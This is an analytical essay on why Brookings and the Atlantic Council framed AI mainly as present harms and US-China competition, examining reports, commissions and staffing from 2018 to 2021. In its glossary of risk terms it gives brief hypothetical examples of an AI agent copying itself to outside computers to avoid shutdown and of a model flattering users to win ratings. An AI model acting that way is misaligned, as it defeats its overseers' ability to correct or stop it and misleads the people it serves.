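# Why Brookings and the Atlantic Council framed AI as present harms and great-power competition

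## Two institutions, two ways of describing AI, and five possible explanations

The Brookings Institution and the Atlantic Council are non-profit think tanks in Washington, D.C., whose researchers try to influence policy by writing reports, testifying before Congress and hosting officials. Both are generalists that cover AI alongside subjects such as tax law, sanctions and the war in Ukraine. When their researchers write about AI, they mostly write about the harm it already does (discrimination, lost jobs, disinformation) or about the contest between the United States and China to lead in it. They have written less about the possibility that the most capable systems could cause mass casualties or escape human control. Whether it is fair to say they "sidelined" these risks depends on what one can expect of a generalist and on why they wrote less about them.

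### Brookings

Brookings began in 1916, when government reformers, including Robert S. Brookings, founded the Institute for Government Research. In 1927 it merged with an economics institute and a graduate school and took its present name. The Brookings Institution's *Our History* describes it as the first private organisation devoted to the fact-based study of national policy. Its scholars were involved in legislation from the start, and one drafted the bill that became the Budget and Accounting Act of 1921. In 1948 the Senate Foreign Relations Committee asked for the institution's help with the Marshall Plan, and Brookings scholars advised on how to organise it. The Brookings Institution's *About Us* gives the current mission as equipping "decisionmakers with nonpartisan research and policy strategies". The four goals listed under it concern economic growth, social opportunity, democratic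 institutions, and peace and security, but not technology.

Brookings had 416 employees on 1 July 2025, of whom 108 were resident fellows or senior fellows, according to its *Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion at Brookings*. That figure leaves out nonresident scholars, who hold a Brookings title but work elsewhere. In the *2025 Annual Report* (2026), every scholar credited under the heading of competing with China on AI is a nonresident. The same report puts operating revenue at $105.9 million for the year to June 2025.

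Brookings has five research programmes, none of them for AI. Its AI work runs through a coordinating body, the Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technology Initiative. The Brookings Institution's *Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technology* lists seven centres in the initiative's network, including the Center for Technology Innovation, the John L. Thornton China Center, the Africa Growth Initiative and a centre for education. Elham Tabassi, previously chief AI adviser at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, became the initiative's director in January 2025 (Brookings Institution, *Elham Tabassi to join Brookings as the new Director of Artificial Intelligence*, 2025).

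### The Atlantic Council

The Atlantic Council was formed to support NATO. In 1961 the former secretaries of state Dean Acheson and Christian Herter, with several other prominent Americans, recommended merging the US citizens' groups that backed the alliance. During the 1960s the Council ran television commercials starring Bob Hope to persuade the public that engagement abroad was worthwhile. Its programmes now reach well beyond Europe and defence, but the Atlantic Council's *Since 1961* traces all of them to the conviction that a strong international system needs a healthy transatlantic relationship, and describes the mission as "constructive US leadership in the world alongside friends and allies". People who work from that premise will probably ask which countries will lead in any new technology.

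The Council is the smaller of the two, though it has grown fast. ProPublica's *Atlantic Council Of The U S Inc*, a compilation of tax filings, shows revenue rising from $22.1 million in 2014 to $69.9 million in 2024. Headcount is less certain. On Think Tanks' *Atlantic Council*, an entry in an international directory of think tanks, lists 60 staff for 2023, 208 for 2024 and 277 for 2025. The tax filings show that the wage bill barely changed between 2023 and 2024, so the jump in staff between those years is almost certainly due to how they were counted.

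The Atlantic Council has five technology units. The Digital Forensic Research Lab investigates disinformation and other online manipulation, and the GeoTech Center works on technology and geopolitics. The other three are the Cyber Statecraft Initiative, the Democracy + Tech Initiative and the Capacity Building Initiative, which provides training. The GeoTech Center has led the Council's largest AI projects. Council staff launched it on 11 March 2020, and its announced founding mission was to encourage collaboration on technology and analyse "global tech competition".

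"New technologies and data are tools," David Bray, the center's first director, said in the Atlantic Council's launch announcement, and human choices decide whether they do good. This is reasonable for most technology, but it attributes all the danger to the user, whereas the worry about advanced AI starts when a system stops behaving like a tool.

### The two framings and the vocabulary of risk

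A framing is a choice about which problem a subject belongs to, and that choice tends to determine the remedy. Under the present-harms framing, AI is a source of damage that people already suffer, such as discrimination, loss of privacy, disinformation and unemployment. In 2019 Nicol Turner Lee, who directs the Center for Technology Innovation, published a piece on detecting and reducing bias in algorithms. Five years later a privacy group cited it in a complaint about OpenAI to the Federal Trade Commission. The commission is the US consumer-protection regulator, so it is the natural place to take a problem framed as unfair treatment of consumers.

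In the great-power framing, world politics is a contest among major states, here chiefly the United States and China, and AI is one of the prizes. For instance, the Brookings scholar Yingyi Ma and a co-author proposed ways for the United States to gain an edge over China in education in an age of AI. Their remedy relies on schools and universities. Neither framing naturally leads to the question of whether a laboratory should test a new model for dangerous abilities before releasing it.

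The split between Brookings on present harms and the Atlantic Council on China is only partial. AllSides' *Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technology Initiative* (2020), a repost of Brookings's description of its AI work, lists "economic and national security, transparency, fairness, and inclusion" together. The Atlantic Council's *Annual Report 2025/2026* describes both research on what generative AI does to the information environment and a relaunched AI commission whose primary goal is to help the United States and its allies lead.

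Writers on the dangers of advanced AI use several terms that are easy to run together:

- **Frontier AI** means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A system that screens job applications can do real harm without coming anywhere near the frontier.
- **Catastrophic risk** is the risk of harm on a very large scale, short of ending humanity. An example would be a model that helps a small group make a biological weapon, or shut down a power grid.
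- **Existential risk** is the risk of human extinction, or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. Extinction is the plain case. A world in which machines hold power for good and people can never win it back would also qualify.
- **Loss of control** describes a situation in which AI systems act against their operators' intentions and nobody can readily stop them. An AI agent that copies itself to outside computers to avoid a shutdown would be a small instance.
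- **Alignment** is the problem of making a system pursue what its developers or users intend. A model that learns to flatter users, because flattered users give it higher ratings, is misaligned in a mild way.

These categories do not map neatly onto the two framings. In 2019 Brookings scholars began a Track II dialogue on AI and national security with counterparts at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Track II dialogues are talks between non-officials on matters that their governments find hard to discuss. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi announced that humans would keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. By Brookings's own account, the agreement drew heavily on ideas from those talks. Its subject is plainly catastrophic risk, and the people who discussed it at the talks were specialists in China and in defence. The agreement covers which decisions people hand to machines,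 but not alignment, or whether a very capable machine would do as it was told.

### What would count as sidelining

Brookings has 108 resident scholars to cover all of public policy, so most subjects have nobody working on them, and nobody would say that it has sidelined them all. A charge of sidelining extinction risk needs more specific evidence. One sign would be a flagship report on AI and its dangers that leaves extinction out. Another would be an author who mentions extinction only to steer readers back to "real" problems, without addressing the argument that it is a risk. The most practical sign is an institution with no programme on the subject and nobody on staff who works on it, since a stray article changes little if no one is there to follow it up.

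An author who fairly presents the case for catastrophic risk and then argues that it is weak has not ignored it. When a paper omits the case, its publication date affects whether unfamiliarity could be the reason. The philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book arguing that advanced AI could end humanity, in 2014, so anyone writing about AI policy in 2018 could have known the idea. After the public extinction warnings of 2023, no author could plausibly claim to be unfamiliar with it.

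The latest annual reports do rather badly on this test. The AI chapter in the Brookings report has nine items, on subjects that include China, bias, political advertising and a method for working in teams with AI. None is about alignment or loss of control. The closest are the nuclear dialogue and a note that Chinasa Okolo, a former fellow, contributed three sections to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, an assessment of risks from general-purpose AI chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The Brookings article that the chapter singles out, though, is Okolo's piece on AI in the Global South. The Atlantic Council's account of its technology programmes covers spyware, digital authoritarianism, foreign influence and competition, but not catastrophic risk from AI itself. The Council does work on other potential catastrophes. Elsewhere in the same document, its security center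 describes exercises on simultaneous nuclear threats from China and North Korea, and work on pandemics and biodefence.

Still, an annual report is publicity. Its compilers choose items that show influence, so they are more likely to feature a citation in a congressional report than a careful paper that no official has cited yet. A gap in the annual report is a reason to look at the research itself.

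The argument here rests on selected cases from 2018 to 2026. A count of everything the two institutions have published on AI, sorted by subject and year, would be better evidence, but the figures at On Think Tanks don't provide one. They list 109 Council publications in 2023 and 210 in 2024, with no division by topic, and even these totals seem unreliable, since the Council's Middle East programmes alone claim more than 300 pieces for 2025. The cases can show whether a particular document discussed a subject, who wrote it, and what reasons the author gave, but not what share of the output dealt with frontier risk or whether that share rose. Choosing articles because they discuss extinction would also make the subject look more common than it was, while choosing only flagship reports would miss blog posts and private briefings that may have discussed it.

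### Five explanations

If frontier risk did have a small place in the two institutions' work, one possible reason is staff. People write about what they know, and lawyers, economists, diplomats and China specialists have expertise in fields other than machine learning. If staff background is the reason, frontier risk should appear soon after an institution hires someone with technical training or a record in risk research, mostly in that person's own work, and fade when the person leaves. Tabassi's arrival at Brookings is close to a natural experiment, since the annual report credits her with writing NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, a widely adopted guide to handling the risks of AI systems. The test is imperfect because expertise in standards only partly overlaps with expertise in loss of control. The staff explanation would be weaker if long-serving generalists took up the subject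 on their own.

Donors, more than staff, might determine which topics a think tank studies, even if nobody has bought a conclusion. Managers can spend general support, meaning donations not tied to a particular project, as they see fit, while restricted gifts come with conditions on their purpose or timing. About two-thirds of the contributions, grants and contracts that Brookings received in the 2025 financial year carried restrictions, which makes work on a subject without a donor hard to sustain. If funding determines topics, work on frontier risk should begin when an earmarked grant arrives and stop when it runs out. Sustained work without such a grant would be evidence against this explanation.

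The audience may also explain the framing. Think tanks prize policy relevance, the norm that research should give officials something they can act on soon with the powers they have. Cecilia Rouse, the president of Brookings, calls its research "an input to improved public policy" and makes this the institution's "strategic North Star". The Atlantic Council puts "the concept of relevance at the heart of its programming and research", according to an undated profile on Idealist, a site for non-profit jobs. If this norm shaped their work, we would expect researchers to take up catastrophic AI risk when officials begin asking about it, and to write about it in terms of powers that officials already hold. A serious study of that risk published years before any hearing would count against this explanation.

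The history of Brookings gives this explanation some support. In 1960 its researchers wrote a report for NASA that partly considered how human societies might react to the discovery of extraterrestrial life. In 2003 a commission that Brookings ran with the American Enterprise Institute, another Washington think tank, began publishing plans for keeping the government going after a catastrophic attack on its main institutions. Brookings was therefore willing to study speculative and extreme subjects, but NASA was the client for the first study, and the second came less than two years after September 11. Two examples over four decades are weak evidence, though they fit the pattern.

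A more innocent explanation is division of labour. A generalist think tank may sensibly leave the technical questions to specialists such as Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, founded in 2019, and focus on what it does well, for example talking to Chinese officials and scholars. If so, it should cite the specialists' work, invite their researchers, and perhaps say explicitly that others cover the subject. If a generalist built its own frontier-risk programme while the specialists were flourishing, that would count against this explanation.

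Finally, the authors may have considered the arguments and found them weak. This is the most respectable explanation but also the hardest to check, because anyone can supply a reason afterwards for having ignored something, and silence is not evidence of judgement. If the explanation is right, the authors should give their reasons in print, in enough detail for a reader to see what evidence would change their minds, and should revise their views when such evidence arrives. A single article can show their reasons, but checking whether they revise requires a later piece, ideally by the same person.

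Each institution's founding purpose probably acts through the other five explanations rather than as a sixth, by shaping whom the institution hires and which officials it writes for.

A single case will rarely separate these explanations, because several would produce the same evidence. An earmarked grant usually pays for a new hire, so a programme that starts with a new grant and a new expert fits both the donor and staffing explanations. Telling them apart would require seeing what happens after the grant ends or the expert leaves. The donor and division-of-labour explanations are also hard to separate. Open Philanthropy, a funder since renamed Coefficient Giving, paid for much of the American research on risks from advanced AI. Where such money goes to specialist institutes, a generalist think tank's silence on those risks could reflect a sensible division of labour or just the lack of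 a grant.

Audience and judgement are the hardest explanations to tell apart. In 2023 officials became interested in extreme AI risk at about the time that capable chatbots gave researchers new reasons to take it seriously, so an author who changed approach that year might have been responding to either. Telling the two apart requires a period when official interest and the evidence move in opposite directions. If governments lose interest while evidence of danger accumulates, authors who follow the evidence should write more about extreme risk, while those who follow their audience should stop writing about it.

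## Brookings's first large AI programme, 2018 to 2020

Brookings launched its AI initiative in 2018, according to a speaker at a Brookings (2024) event on technology and work. John Allen, a retired Marine general, had become president in November 2017. He and Darrell West, the vice president who ran governance research, wrote the main AI report of 2018. Officials were then asking about jobs, bias and competitiveness, so we can't tell from the texts of these years whether Brookings chose those subjects to suit its audience or because its writers judged them important. The texts are better evidence on whether staff backgrounds shaped the framing, because the writers' careers are on record.

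### The 2018 report

West and Allen (2018), in *How artificial intelligence is transforming the world*, wrote for readers who knew little about the technology. They went through its uses in finance, national security, health care, criminal justice, transport and city services, and then took up data access, bias, transparency and legal liability. Their nine recommendations were:

- more access to data for researchers
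- more federal money for unclassified research
- digital education and workforce training
- a federal advisory committee on AI
- work with state and local officials
- regulation of broad principles, not particular algorithms
- serious treatment of bias complaints
- "mechanisms for human oversight and control"
- penalties for malicious use, and better cybersecurity

The eighth recommendation does not address loss of control, though its heading suggests it does. West and Allen repeat three rules from the computer scientist Oren Etzioni: AI should obey the laws that bind people, disclose that it is a machine, and keep information confidential. They also cite a suggestion from the engineering body IEEE that designers program systems for "nondeception" and "honesty", and an experiment that asked 1.3 million people whom a runaway car should kill. The IEEE's suggestion comes closest to alignment,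 but it relies on designers writing good behaviour into the software, and a system that learns from data may not learn what they intended. The report does not discuss superintelligence.

The paper's most alarming pages are about war. Allen had helped to coin the term "hyperwar" for combat in which machines make decisions so fast that human commanders struggle to keep up. He and West expected commanders to hand over routine decisions, and "in special circumstances, key decisions", to AI. They treated human control as a possible handicap, writing that China and Russia were less troubled by the ethics of autonomous weapons and that the West's ability to compete would depend on where it kept its "humans in the loop". They concluded that the United States should prepare for hyperwar. A reader worried about catastrophe could conclude instead that two sides, each dropping its checks to keep pace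 with the other, could stumble into disaster even if every machine obeyed its orders.

Present harms and China often appear together. The section on criminal justice describes a Chicago police list that scored 400,000 people from 0 to 500 on their risk of offending, and reports critics' fear that such tools unfairly target people of colour. It then turns to China's "Sharp Eyes" programme, which combines video, social media activity, purchases and travel records into a "police cloud", and calls China the world's leading AI-powered surveillance state. The section thus treats much the same technique as a civil-rights problem in the United States and as a mark of the rival system in China. Both descriptions are fair, and the two kinds of danger they present both come from the people who run the software.

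The footnotes show that the two authors had come close to the literature on advanced AI. They cite Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, a laboratory set up to build general AI safely, but only for a figure on federal research spending. Their passage on hackers and other malicious users cites *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a February 2018 paper whose lead author worked at Nick Bostrom's institute in Oxford. That citation is reasonable, since the paper was about misuse, but it is hard to believe that they were reading this material and had never come across the worry about loss of control. They end by suggesting that AI may become "the single most influential human innovation in history", but do not consider whether AI itself could go wrong on that scale.

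West and Allen's agenda was close to that of Congress. They backed a bill, introduced in December 2017, that proposed a federal advisory committee on AI. By their account, the committee's questions included competitiveness, jobs, education, bias, rural impact and consumer impact, but not the safety of advanced systems. The only change they asked for was a report in 180 days instead of 540, because the field was moving so fast.

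### Scholars and their own fields

The programme widened later in 2018 with *A Blueprint for the Future of AI*, a series in which scholars from across Brookings examined the effect of AI "on their field of study". The subjects included algorithms that assign children to schools and the uneven geography of automation. In his introduction, which the legal research blog beSpacific reproduced as *A blueprint for the future of AI*, Allen mentions "minimizing the risks to humanity along the way" but doesn't say what those risks are. He explains that scholars had "stepped forward" to write within "their relevant areas of expertise", and that each paper would pair a challenge with possible policy solutions.

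This is probably the best evidence for the staff explanation. If an institution asks its education scholars what AI means for education and its labour economists what it means for work, it will get good papers on those subjects. Unless someone on the staff already studies alignment, it won't get a paper on that, even if nobody decides to leave the subject out.

Brookings also published work on competition between states. *Artificial intelligence and the future of geopolitics*, from November 2018, opens with Vladimir Putin's remark that whoever leads in AI will rule the world. The remark was already widely quoted, and The Japan Times (2018) had used it in an editorial that March. The economist Indermit Gill returned to it in January 2020, in Brookings' *Whoever leads in artificial intelligence in 2030 will rule the world* (2020), whose full title adds "until 2100".

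Gill treated AI as the fourth general-purpose technology, after steam, electricity and information technology. The gap between invention and widespread use had roughly halved each time, from about 80 years for steam to 20 for information technology, and he expected about ten for AI. He argued that countries can't skip a stage, so leadership would go to whoever best combined heavy investment, quick adoption by business, and taxes and transfers that share out the gains. China was strongest in investment, the United States in business adoption and Western Europe in sharing the gains. Gill thought the United States was most likely to lead, provided that it repaired its health care, its public education, and competition in technology and finance.

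The harm Gill discusses in the essay is inequality. He didn't expect mass unemployment, but he thought that automation would shift income from workers to owners of capital, and that countries with efficient redistribution would therefore have an advantage. This argument connects present harms to great-power competition by treating fairness as a source of national strength. He doesn't discuss safety or loss of control, even though his forecast runs for eighty years, so the distance of those risks can't be the whole reason. In effect, he assumes that AI will still be a tool under national control in 2100, without defending the assumption.

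### *Turning Point* and the questions about control

West and Allen expanded their report into a book, *Turning Point* (West and Allen, 2020), which Brookings's press released on 28 July 2020. The book has case studies of health care, education, transport, e-commerce and defence, and a review from the libertarian Cato Institute notes sections on AI policy in China and the European Union. Its recommendations include ethical principles, stronger government oversight, outside audits for bias, tighter privacy rules, insurance against AI risks and penalties for malicious use. At a Brookings webinar that August (*Why the World Is at a Turning Point with Artificial Intelligence*, 2020), West also proposed "AI impact statements", modelled on environmental ones, for publicly financed systems that affect millions of people. He wanted Congress to revive its Office of Technology Assessment, which it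 had closed in 1995.

The publisher's description lists "perhaps a broad threat to humanity itself" among the fears AI had raised, and a cover endorsement from the CNN journalist Jake Tapper mentions warnings of "the end of the human race". Readers and interviewers asked the authors about this threat.

At the webinar an audience member asked how to keep AI from becoming an instrument for evil. The first speaker to answer took the question to be about loss of human control, which he called "the message Hollywood has been giving us for years". He said the book was optimistic because "humans are still in charge of the technology" and societies had always dealt with new technologies through laws and regulation. The transcript attributes this answer to Allen, but it was probably West's, because the next speaker, also labelled Allen, begins by offering to "come in behind this as well".

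In July, the host of the Brookings podcast *Will artificial intelligence lead to utopia or dystopia?* (2020) asked which fears were realistic. Either West or Allen called the idea of a robot enslaving humanity "vastly overblown" and said that people would not have to worry about it for generations. Bias in lending, by contrast, was "a very reasonable concern". The transcript again attributes the answer to Allen, but the words again sound like West's.

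West was blunter in a Reddit question session around the book's release. He agreed that Elon Musk was right to fear AI, "but not for the reasons he gives", and named fairness, bias, transparency and human safety as the true dangers. Asked about machine consciousness, he said that it was generations away and did not worry him, and that the book dealt with the "real problems". Another participant raised the alignment problem, asking how developers could keep a sophisticated system's goals in line with their own. West recommended building ethics into design, hiring ethicists and setting up internal reviews. An ethicist can help a company decide what its system should do, but the participant had asked how to make sure the system would do it.

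In one exchange, someone asked which government agency could halt a company's development of a dangerous AI. West replied that oversight depended on where the AI was used, so the Department of Transportation dealt with cars and the Food and Drug Administration with medicine. This was an accurate account of American law, but it meant that no agency was responsible for a general model that might be dangerous before anyone had put it to a particular use. West didn't mention this gap.

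The argument in these answers is that enslavement by machines would need AI far beyond anything that existed, that such AI was generations off, and that the law would have time to respond, as it always had. The first step addresses only a weak version of the concern. Bostrom's case needs only a very capable system with a badly chosen goal, not a malevolent or conscious robot, and neither author discussed that version. They gave no source for "generations". Allen himself weakened the claim about the law at the end of the webinar. When Turner Lee asked whether policy would ever catch up with AI, West answered yes, "because it always has", but Allen said that policy had always lagged behind technology and that "we can't afford to have that latency" now.

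Steering the audience back to the "real" problems in this way is a mild form of sidelining. It would be unfair to make too much of it, because people answer live questions on Reddit in a few sentences and aren't expected to review the literature. But several people did give the authors a chance to engage with the stronger argument.

Allen went further on military dangers. The webinar's moderator read out a sentence from the book warning that the nature of war may change for the first time as human control diminishes. Allen doubted that any algorithm could yet judge necessity and proportion in the use of force. He also wanted talks with China and Russia about agreements, modelled on arms control, to "restrain and constrain the capabilities of artificial intelligence". He based this proposal on the laws of war rather than on a theory about how AI systems might behave. It was more drastic than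 anything in the book's published list of recommendations, and it fitted with the dialogue that Brookings scholars had begun in Beijing the year before.

### What AI could do at the time

How harshly to judge this work depends on what AI could do at the time. In March 2018, The Japan Times cited victories over chess and Go masters as AI's celebrated feats. Most systems in commercial use did one job, such as flagging a suspicious payment or reading a scan, and did it unevenly. Face recognition worked well for white people and worse for others. An Uber test car had killed a pedestrian in Arizona a month before the Brookings report came out. In 2020 the podcast's host said that AI systems tended to be "very good at one thing", which was true of nearly every system a policymaker was likely to encounter.

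A well-known AI forecast had also just failed. West told the webinar that, a few years earlier, people had predicted large numbers of self-driving cars in major cities by 2020, but progress had slowed. That failure gave him a decent reason to discount other confident predictions about AI.

Still, there was contrary evidence by the time the book came out in July 2020. In late May, OpenAI had published its paper on GPT-3, a language model that could translate, answer questions and write passable prose after seeing a few examples, without retraining for each task. It made things up and often became incoherent, and few people outside the field had access to it. The book could hardly have taken GPT-3 into account, but its authors could have done so when they updated the accompanying Brookings glossary in October 2021. The glossary says artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can switch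 between tasks as people do, is what "filmmakers love to portray", and reports a debate among experts over whether it would take "50 or 100 years or more". It describes chatbots as tools for answering frequently asked questions.

In 2018 it was reasonable to put bias and accidents first, but less reasonable to give the longer-term problem no space at all. The case for working on that problem early rested on the claim that it was hard and might take decades to solve, not on what the systems of the day could do. Someone who believes that general AI is fifty years away can accept that claim.

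### The authors and their subjects

According to Brookings' *Darrell West*, West came to Brookings from Brown University, where he was a professor of political science and directed a public policy centre. When a Reddit user asked what had got him his job, he credited 26 years of teaching politics and policy. His work on AI follows from that background and deals with who should decide, which agency should act and what Congress should pass. He also wrote about alarming subjects in his own field. InsidePolitics' *Brookings Reports by Darrell M. West* includes a September 2021 piece on whether the United States was heading for another civil war.

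Allen, a former commander of NATO forces in Afghanistan, published his first article on hyperwar in July 2017, four months before he became president of Brookings. He wrote it with the technology entrepreneur Amir Husain. At Brookings' forum *The Dawn of a New Era* (2018), held in June, Allen moderated the panel on security. West moderated discussion of transport and health care, and Nicol Turner Lee moderated discussion of policy and law.

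Turner Lee, a sociologist, had worked at the Multicultural Media, Telecom and Internet Council, which campaigns for minority participation in those industries. At Brookings she wrote about the digital divide and ran the AI Bias Initiative. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, wrote about how to regulate technology companies. Cameron Kerry, once general counsel and acting secretary of the Commerce Department, worked on privacy and, with Joshua Meltzer, on AI cooperation between the United States and the European Union. Turner Lee, Wheeler and Kerry each worked on AI topics that continued their earlier jobs.

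A lack of technical training explains Alex Engler's work less well. He was a data scientist with more technical training than most of his colleagues, yet in these years he wrote about matters such as hiring software that discriminates against disabled applicants. Technical skill evidently wasn't enough to turn an author towards frontier risk. Most data scientists in 2019 had no more to do with alignment than lawyers did, and the skill Brookings lacked was much narrower than machine learning.

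The lead authors seem to have understood the technology poorly. The 2018 report suggests that some high-speed stock trading already drew on "quantum bits", when quantum computers were still laboratory machines. It also describes lidar, which measures distance with laser light, as a combination of light and radar. These are small slips, but authors who make them would have had trouble judging a technical dispute about how a trained system acquires its goals. Etzioni, the expert they relied on for rules about AI, was a public sceptic on this question and had written an article in 2016 arguing that experts did not see superintelligent AI as a threat to humanity. He later endorsed *Turning Point*.

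West and Allen wrote about other subjects in which they had no training. They discussed lymph-node scans, though neither was a radiologist. Allen, a general, wrote a paper on schools for the Blueprint series, *Why we need to rethink education in the artificial intelligence age*, which Big Education Ape reposted. Like other generalists, they could have read up on alignment. Their backgrounds explain which problems occurred to them first and why their remedies were laws, ethicists and military readiness, but don't fully explain why they left out alignment after taking on so many other subjects.

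### Did Brookings hire for the subjects?

The careers could also match the topics because Brookings first decided to work on bias and defence, then hired a sociologist of technology and a general to do it. Their backgrounds would then be a result of the framing, not its cause.

The dates suggest that in 2018 Brookings mostly turned people it already had towards AI. Allen, a former commander in Afghanistan, brought the idea of hyperwar with him, but there is no sign that the trustees chose him for his views on AI. West had published a Brookings report on driverless cars in 2016, and Kerry was already writing there about investment in them in 2017, before the AI initiative existed. The Blueprint series drew on scholars who had come to Brookings for other reasons.

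By 2020 there is more evidence for the reverse reading, that Brookings chose leaders partly because they worked on subjects it already valued. Turner Lee had just become director of the Center for Technology Innovation, and Allen told the webinar audience that this was "a great moment for Brookings", because her work on AI bias would be very important to the institution. A centre's director has a large say in its next appointments, so an emphasis that began with the existing staff could continue for years.

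Neither reading explains why nobody filled the post. A new initiative is an obvious occasion to bring in a new kind of expert, and in 2018 a small number of AI safety researchers were already working at Oxford, at Berkeley and in a few companies. The outside speakers at the June 2018 forum included a cybersecurity official from the Department of Homeland Security and staff from Microsoft, IBM and Intel.

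## The Atlantic Council's technology commission of 2021

Brookings had asked its own scholars to write about AI. The Atlantic Council instead brought together executives, former officials and members of Congress, and had them agree on recommendations for governments. The Council announced this Commission on the Geopolitical Impacts of New Technologies and Data when it launched the GeoTech Center in March 2020, on the day the World Health Organization declared COVID-19 a pandemic. It promised a report later that year, timed to inform legislators, but released it on 26 May 2021.

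### Members and mandate

In the Atlantic Council's *Report of the Commission on the Geopolitical Impacts of New Technologies* (2021), the commissioners looked ahead to 2031 and asked how the United States and other countries could keep their lead in science and technology, make supply chains and digital infrastructure trustworthy, and protect global health.

The commission's co-chairs were John Goodman, who ran the government contractor Accenture Federal Services, and Teresa Carlson of the software company Splunk (Atlantic Council press release, 2021). The other 14 commissioners included executives from Amazon Web Services and Accenture, a former secretary of homeland security, a retired admiral, a university president and Vint Cerf, who helped design the internet. None of the 16 was known for work on AI safety. Accenture Federal Services and Amazon Web Services supported the commission financially.

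Four members of Congress, two from each party, served as honorary co-chairs. They were Senators Mark Warner and Rob Portman and Representatives Suzan DelBene and Michael McCaul.

The commissioners made 38 numbered recommendations, plus an unnumbered set on training workers. They wanted a national technology strategy, a technology partnership among democracies, a federal privacy standard, constant monitoring of the software that federal agencies use, stress tests for supply chains, a global pandemic warning system and better protection for satellites. They worried about falling behind, noting that between 2000 and 2017 government research spending grew by 4.3 per cent a year in the United States and 17.3 per cent a year in China. They also wrote that new technologies were making social inequality worse, so the report covers the Council's usual concerns and many of Brookings's.

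### What the commissioners wrote about AI

AI has a small place in the Atlantic Council report. Quantum technology gets half a chapter and five recommendations, while the two recommendations devoted to AI share a page. One is that Congress fund projects that demonstrate how AI can improve public services. The other is for a framework for assessing the "ethical, social, trust, and governance considerations" that particular uses of AI raise. Neither is among the roughly twenty priorities in the executive summary. The press release lists the demonstration projects as a key recommendation but omits the framework.

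The proposed technology strategy also sets a research goal for each field. The goal for AI is "testable, tunable, and trusted" algorithms that cope with poor data and need much less data, power and time than the algorithms of 2021. But the main lesson of GPT-3, which OpenAI had published a year earlier, was that developers could get more capable systems by using more data and computing power. The most capable models of the next few years came from that approach.

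The passage closest to loss of control is in the same list, under autonomous systems and robotics. The commissioners wanted common protocols for testing such systems and "for evaluating emergent behaviors". An emergent behaviour is one that arises when parts act together, though nobody designed it into any of them. For example, delivery robots that each follow a sensible rule for avoiding collisions might bring a street to a standstill. This is a real problem of control, but the commissioners mentioned it only in a phrase, without explaining what they feared or who should do the evaluating. The goal also covers robots and energy systems, and AI has a separate entry.

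In its recommendation on satellites, the commission asked for less human control. It called on the Defense Department and NASA to use AI to "minimize or eliminate human requirements" for steering satellites and analysing the data they collect, so that decisions come faster. The recommendation includes no check on what the AI does. At Brookings, John Allen had made a similar argument about speed in war, but he treated the loss of human control as a concern.

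The commissioners wrote about catastrophes such as bioterrorism, engineered pathogens, and an enemy taking over critical infrastructure to stop the United States from responding to an attack. They blamed much of the damage from COVID-19 on leaders who recognised the threat late and on the lack of a good warning system. The disasters they planned for came from nature, hostile states or criminals, and none of the 38 recommendations is about losing control of AI.

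The commission's recommendations leave out extinction, and such an omission from a flagship report was one of the signs of sidelining proposed earlier. It is weaker evidence here than it would be in a report on AI alone, because the commissioners had to cover six broad groups of technologies. They did, however, include a topic as narrow as the cybersecurity of small satellites.

### How a recommendation becomes relevant

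In *Think Tanks in America* (2012), the sociologist Thomas Medvetz places think tanks between academia, politics, business and the media. They depend on these fields for scholarly credibility, access to officials, money and publicity. A think tank loses access to officials if it moves too far towards the universities and loses credibility if it moves too close to its corporate donors, so its managers spend much of their effort keeping a balance.

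A commission is a convenient way to do this. The university president gives the findings some scholarly credibility, the former officials have useful contacts, the companies provide money and practical knowledge, and the members of Congress help attract journalists to the launch. DelBene and McCaul spoke at the launch of Atlantic Council (2021).

So many different people can only sign a text that they all find acceptable. David Bray, who directed both the center and the commission, said the report represented "the consensus" of public and private leaders on "practical steps forward". The honorary co-chairs probably did not argue over every line, but the staff of a commission like this have good reason to drop any claim that would embarrass a senator or a company paying for the work.

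Nearly every recommendation in the Atlantic Council report begins with "Congress should" or "The administration should", and most go on to name an agency, a law or a programme. Officials can therefore see which recommendations are their job to act on.

Nobody in the group had much reason to object to the AI demonstration projects. Accenture and Amazon sell technology to governments, so their executives had an interest in governments using more AI. The legislators could expect grants for states and towns. Anyone worried about present harms could point to the projects' stated aims of reducing inequality and using AI to "enhance, rather than replace, human work".

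The commissioners proposed that Congress authorise and fund the projects, and that one of the National Laboratories or a new federally funded research centre manage them, with support from state and local grants and partnerships with companies. The projects would cover health care, job training and food production, among other areas. The commissioners did not say how much money Congress should appropriate, but their proposal needed little else to become a bill.

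The commissioners wanted the administration to request the ethics framework from the National Academy of Sciences, which advises the government, and to have the academy identify where new federal rules were needed. This avoided an argument, because executives and legislators who disagreed about regulating AI could all agree to ask for a study.

Some of the commission's ideas came from its own honorary co-chairs. The commissioners cited DelBene's privacy bill, and the privacy standard they proposed shares its main features: clear notice, consent, independent audits and a federal rule that overrides conflicting state laws. They cited Warner's bill on technology partnerships among democracies and recommended such a partnership. They also cited Portman's Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, which Congress had already passed as part of a defence bill. McCaul then endorsed the report on House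 Foreign Affairs Committee letterhead, and the Atlantic Council (2021) published his letter.

This exchange lets a legislator with a stalled bill show colleagues that industry and retired officials support it, and lets the Council show that Congress takes its work seriously. But legislators who hear their own proposals from a think tank are less likely to learn about a problem they have missed.

### What a recommendation on loss of control would have lacked

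If a commissioner had proposed a recommendation on loss of control in 2020, it would have been hard to say which agency should receive it. American regulators oversaw AI according to its use, as Darrell West had pointed out on Reddit. The commission's ethics framework is similarly limited to "specific current and future use cases".

The commissioners also had no obvious bill to cite. The proposed AI laws they summarised dealt with accuracy, bias, discrimination, privacy and security. There was no accepted test for whether a model was becoming dangerous, so a legislator could not have written a rule with a threshold.

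The commissioners could also point to recent events for their other subjects. Hackers had inserted malicious code into an update of SolarWinds software that as many as 18,000 customers downloaded. A chip shortage was hurting carmakers, and the pandemic was still killing people. The case for worrying about loss of control, by contrast, rested on arguments and some small laboratory examples. Finally, the technology executives would have had to endorse the idea that their industry might build something it couldn't control.

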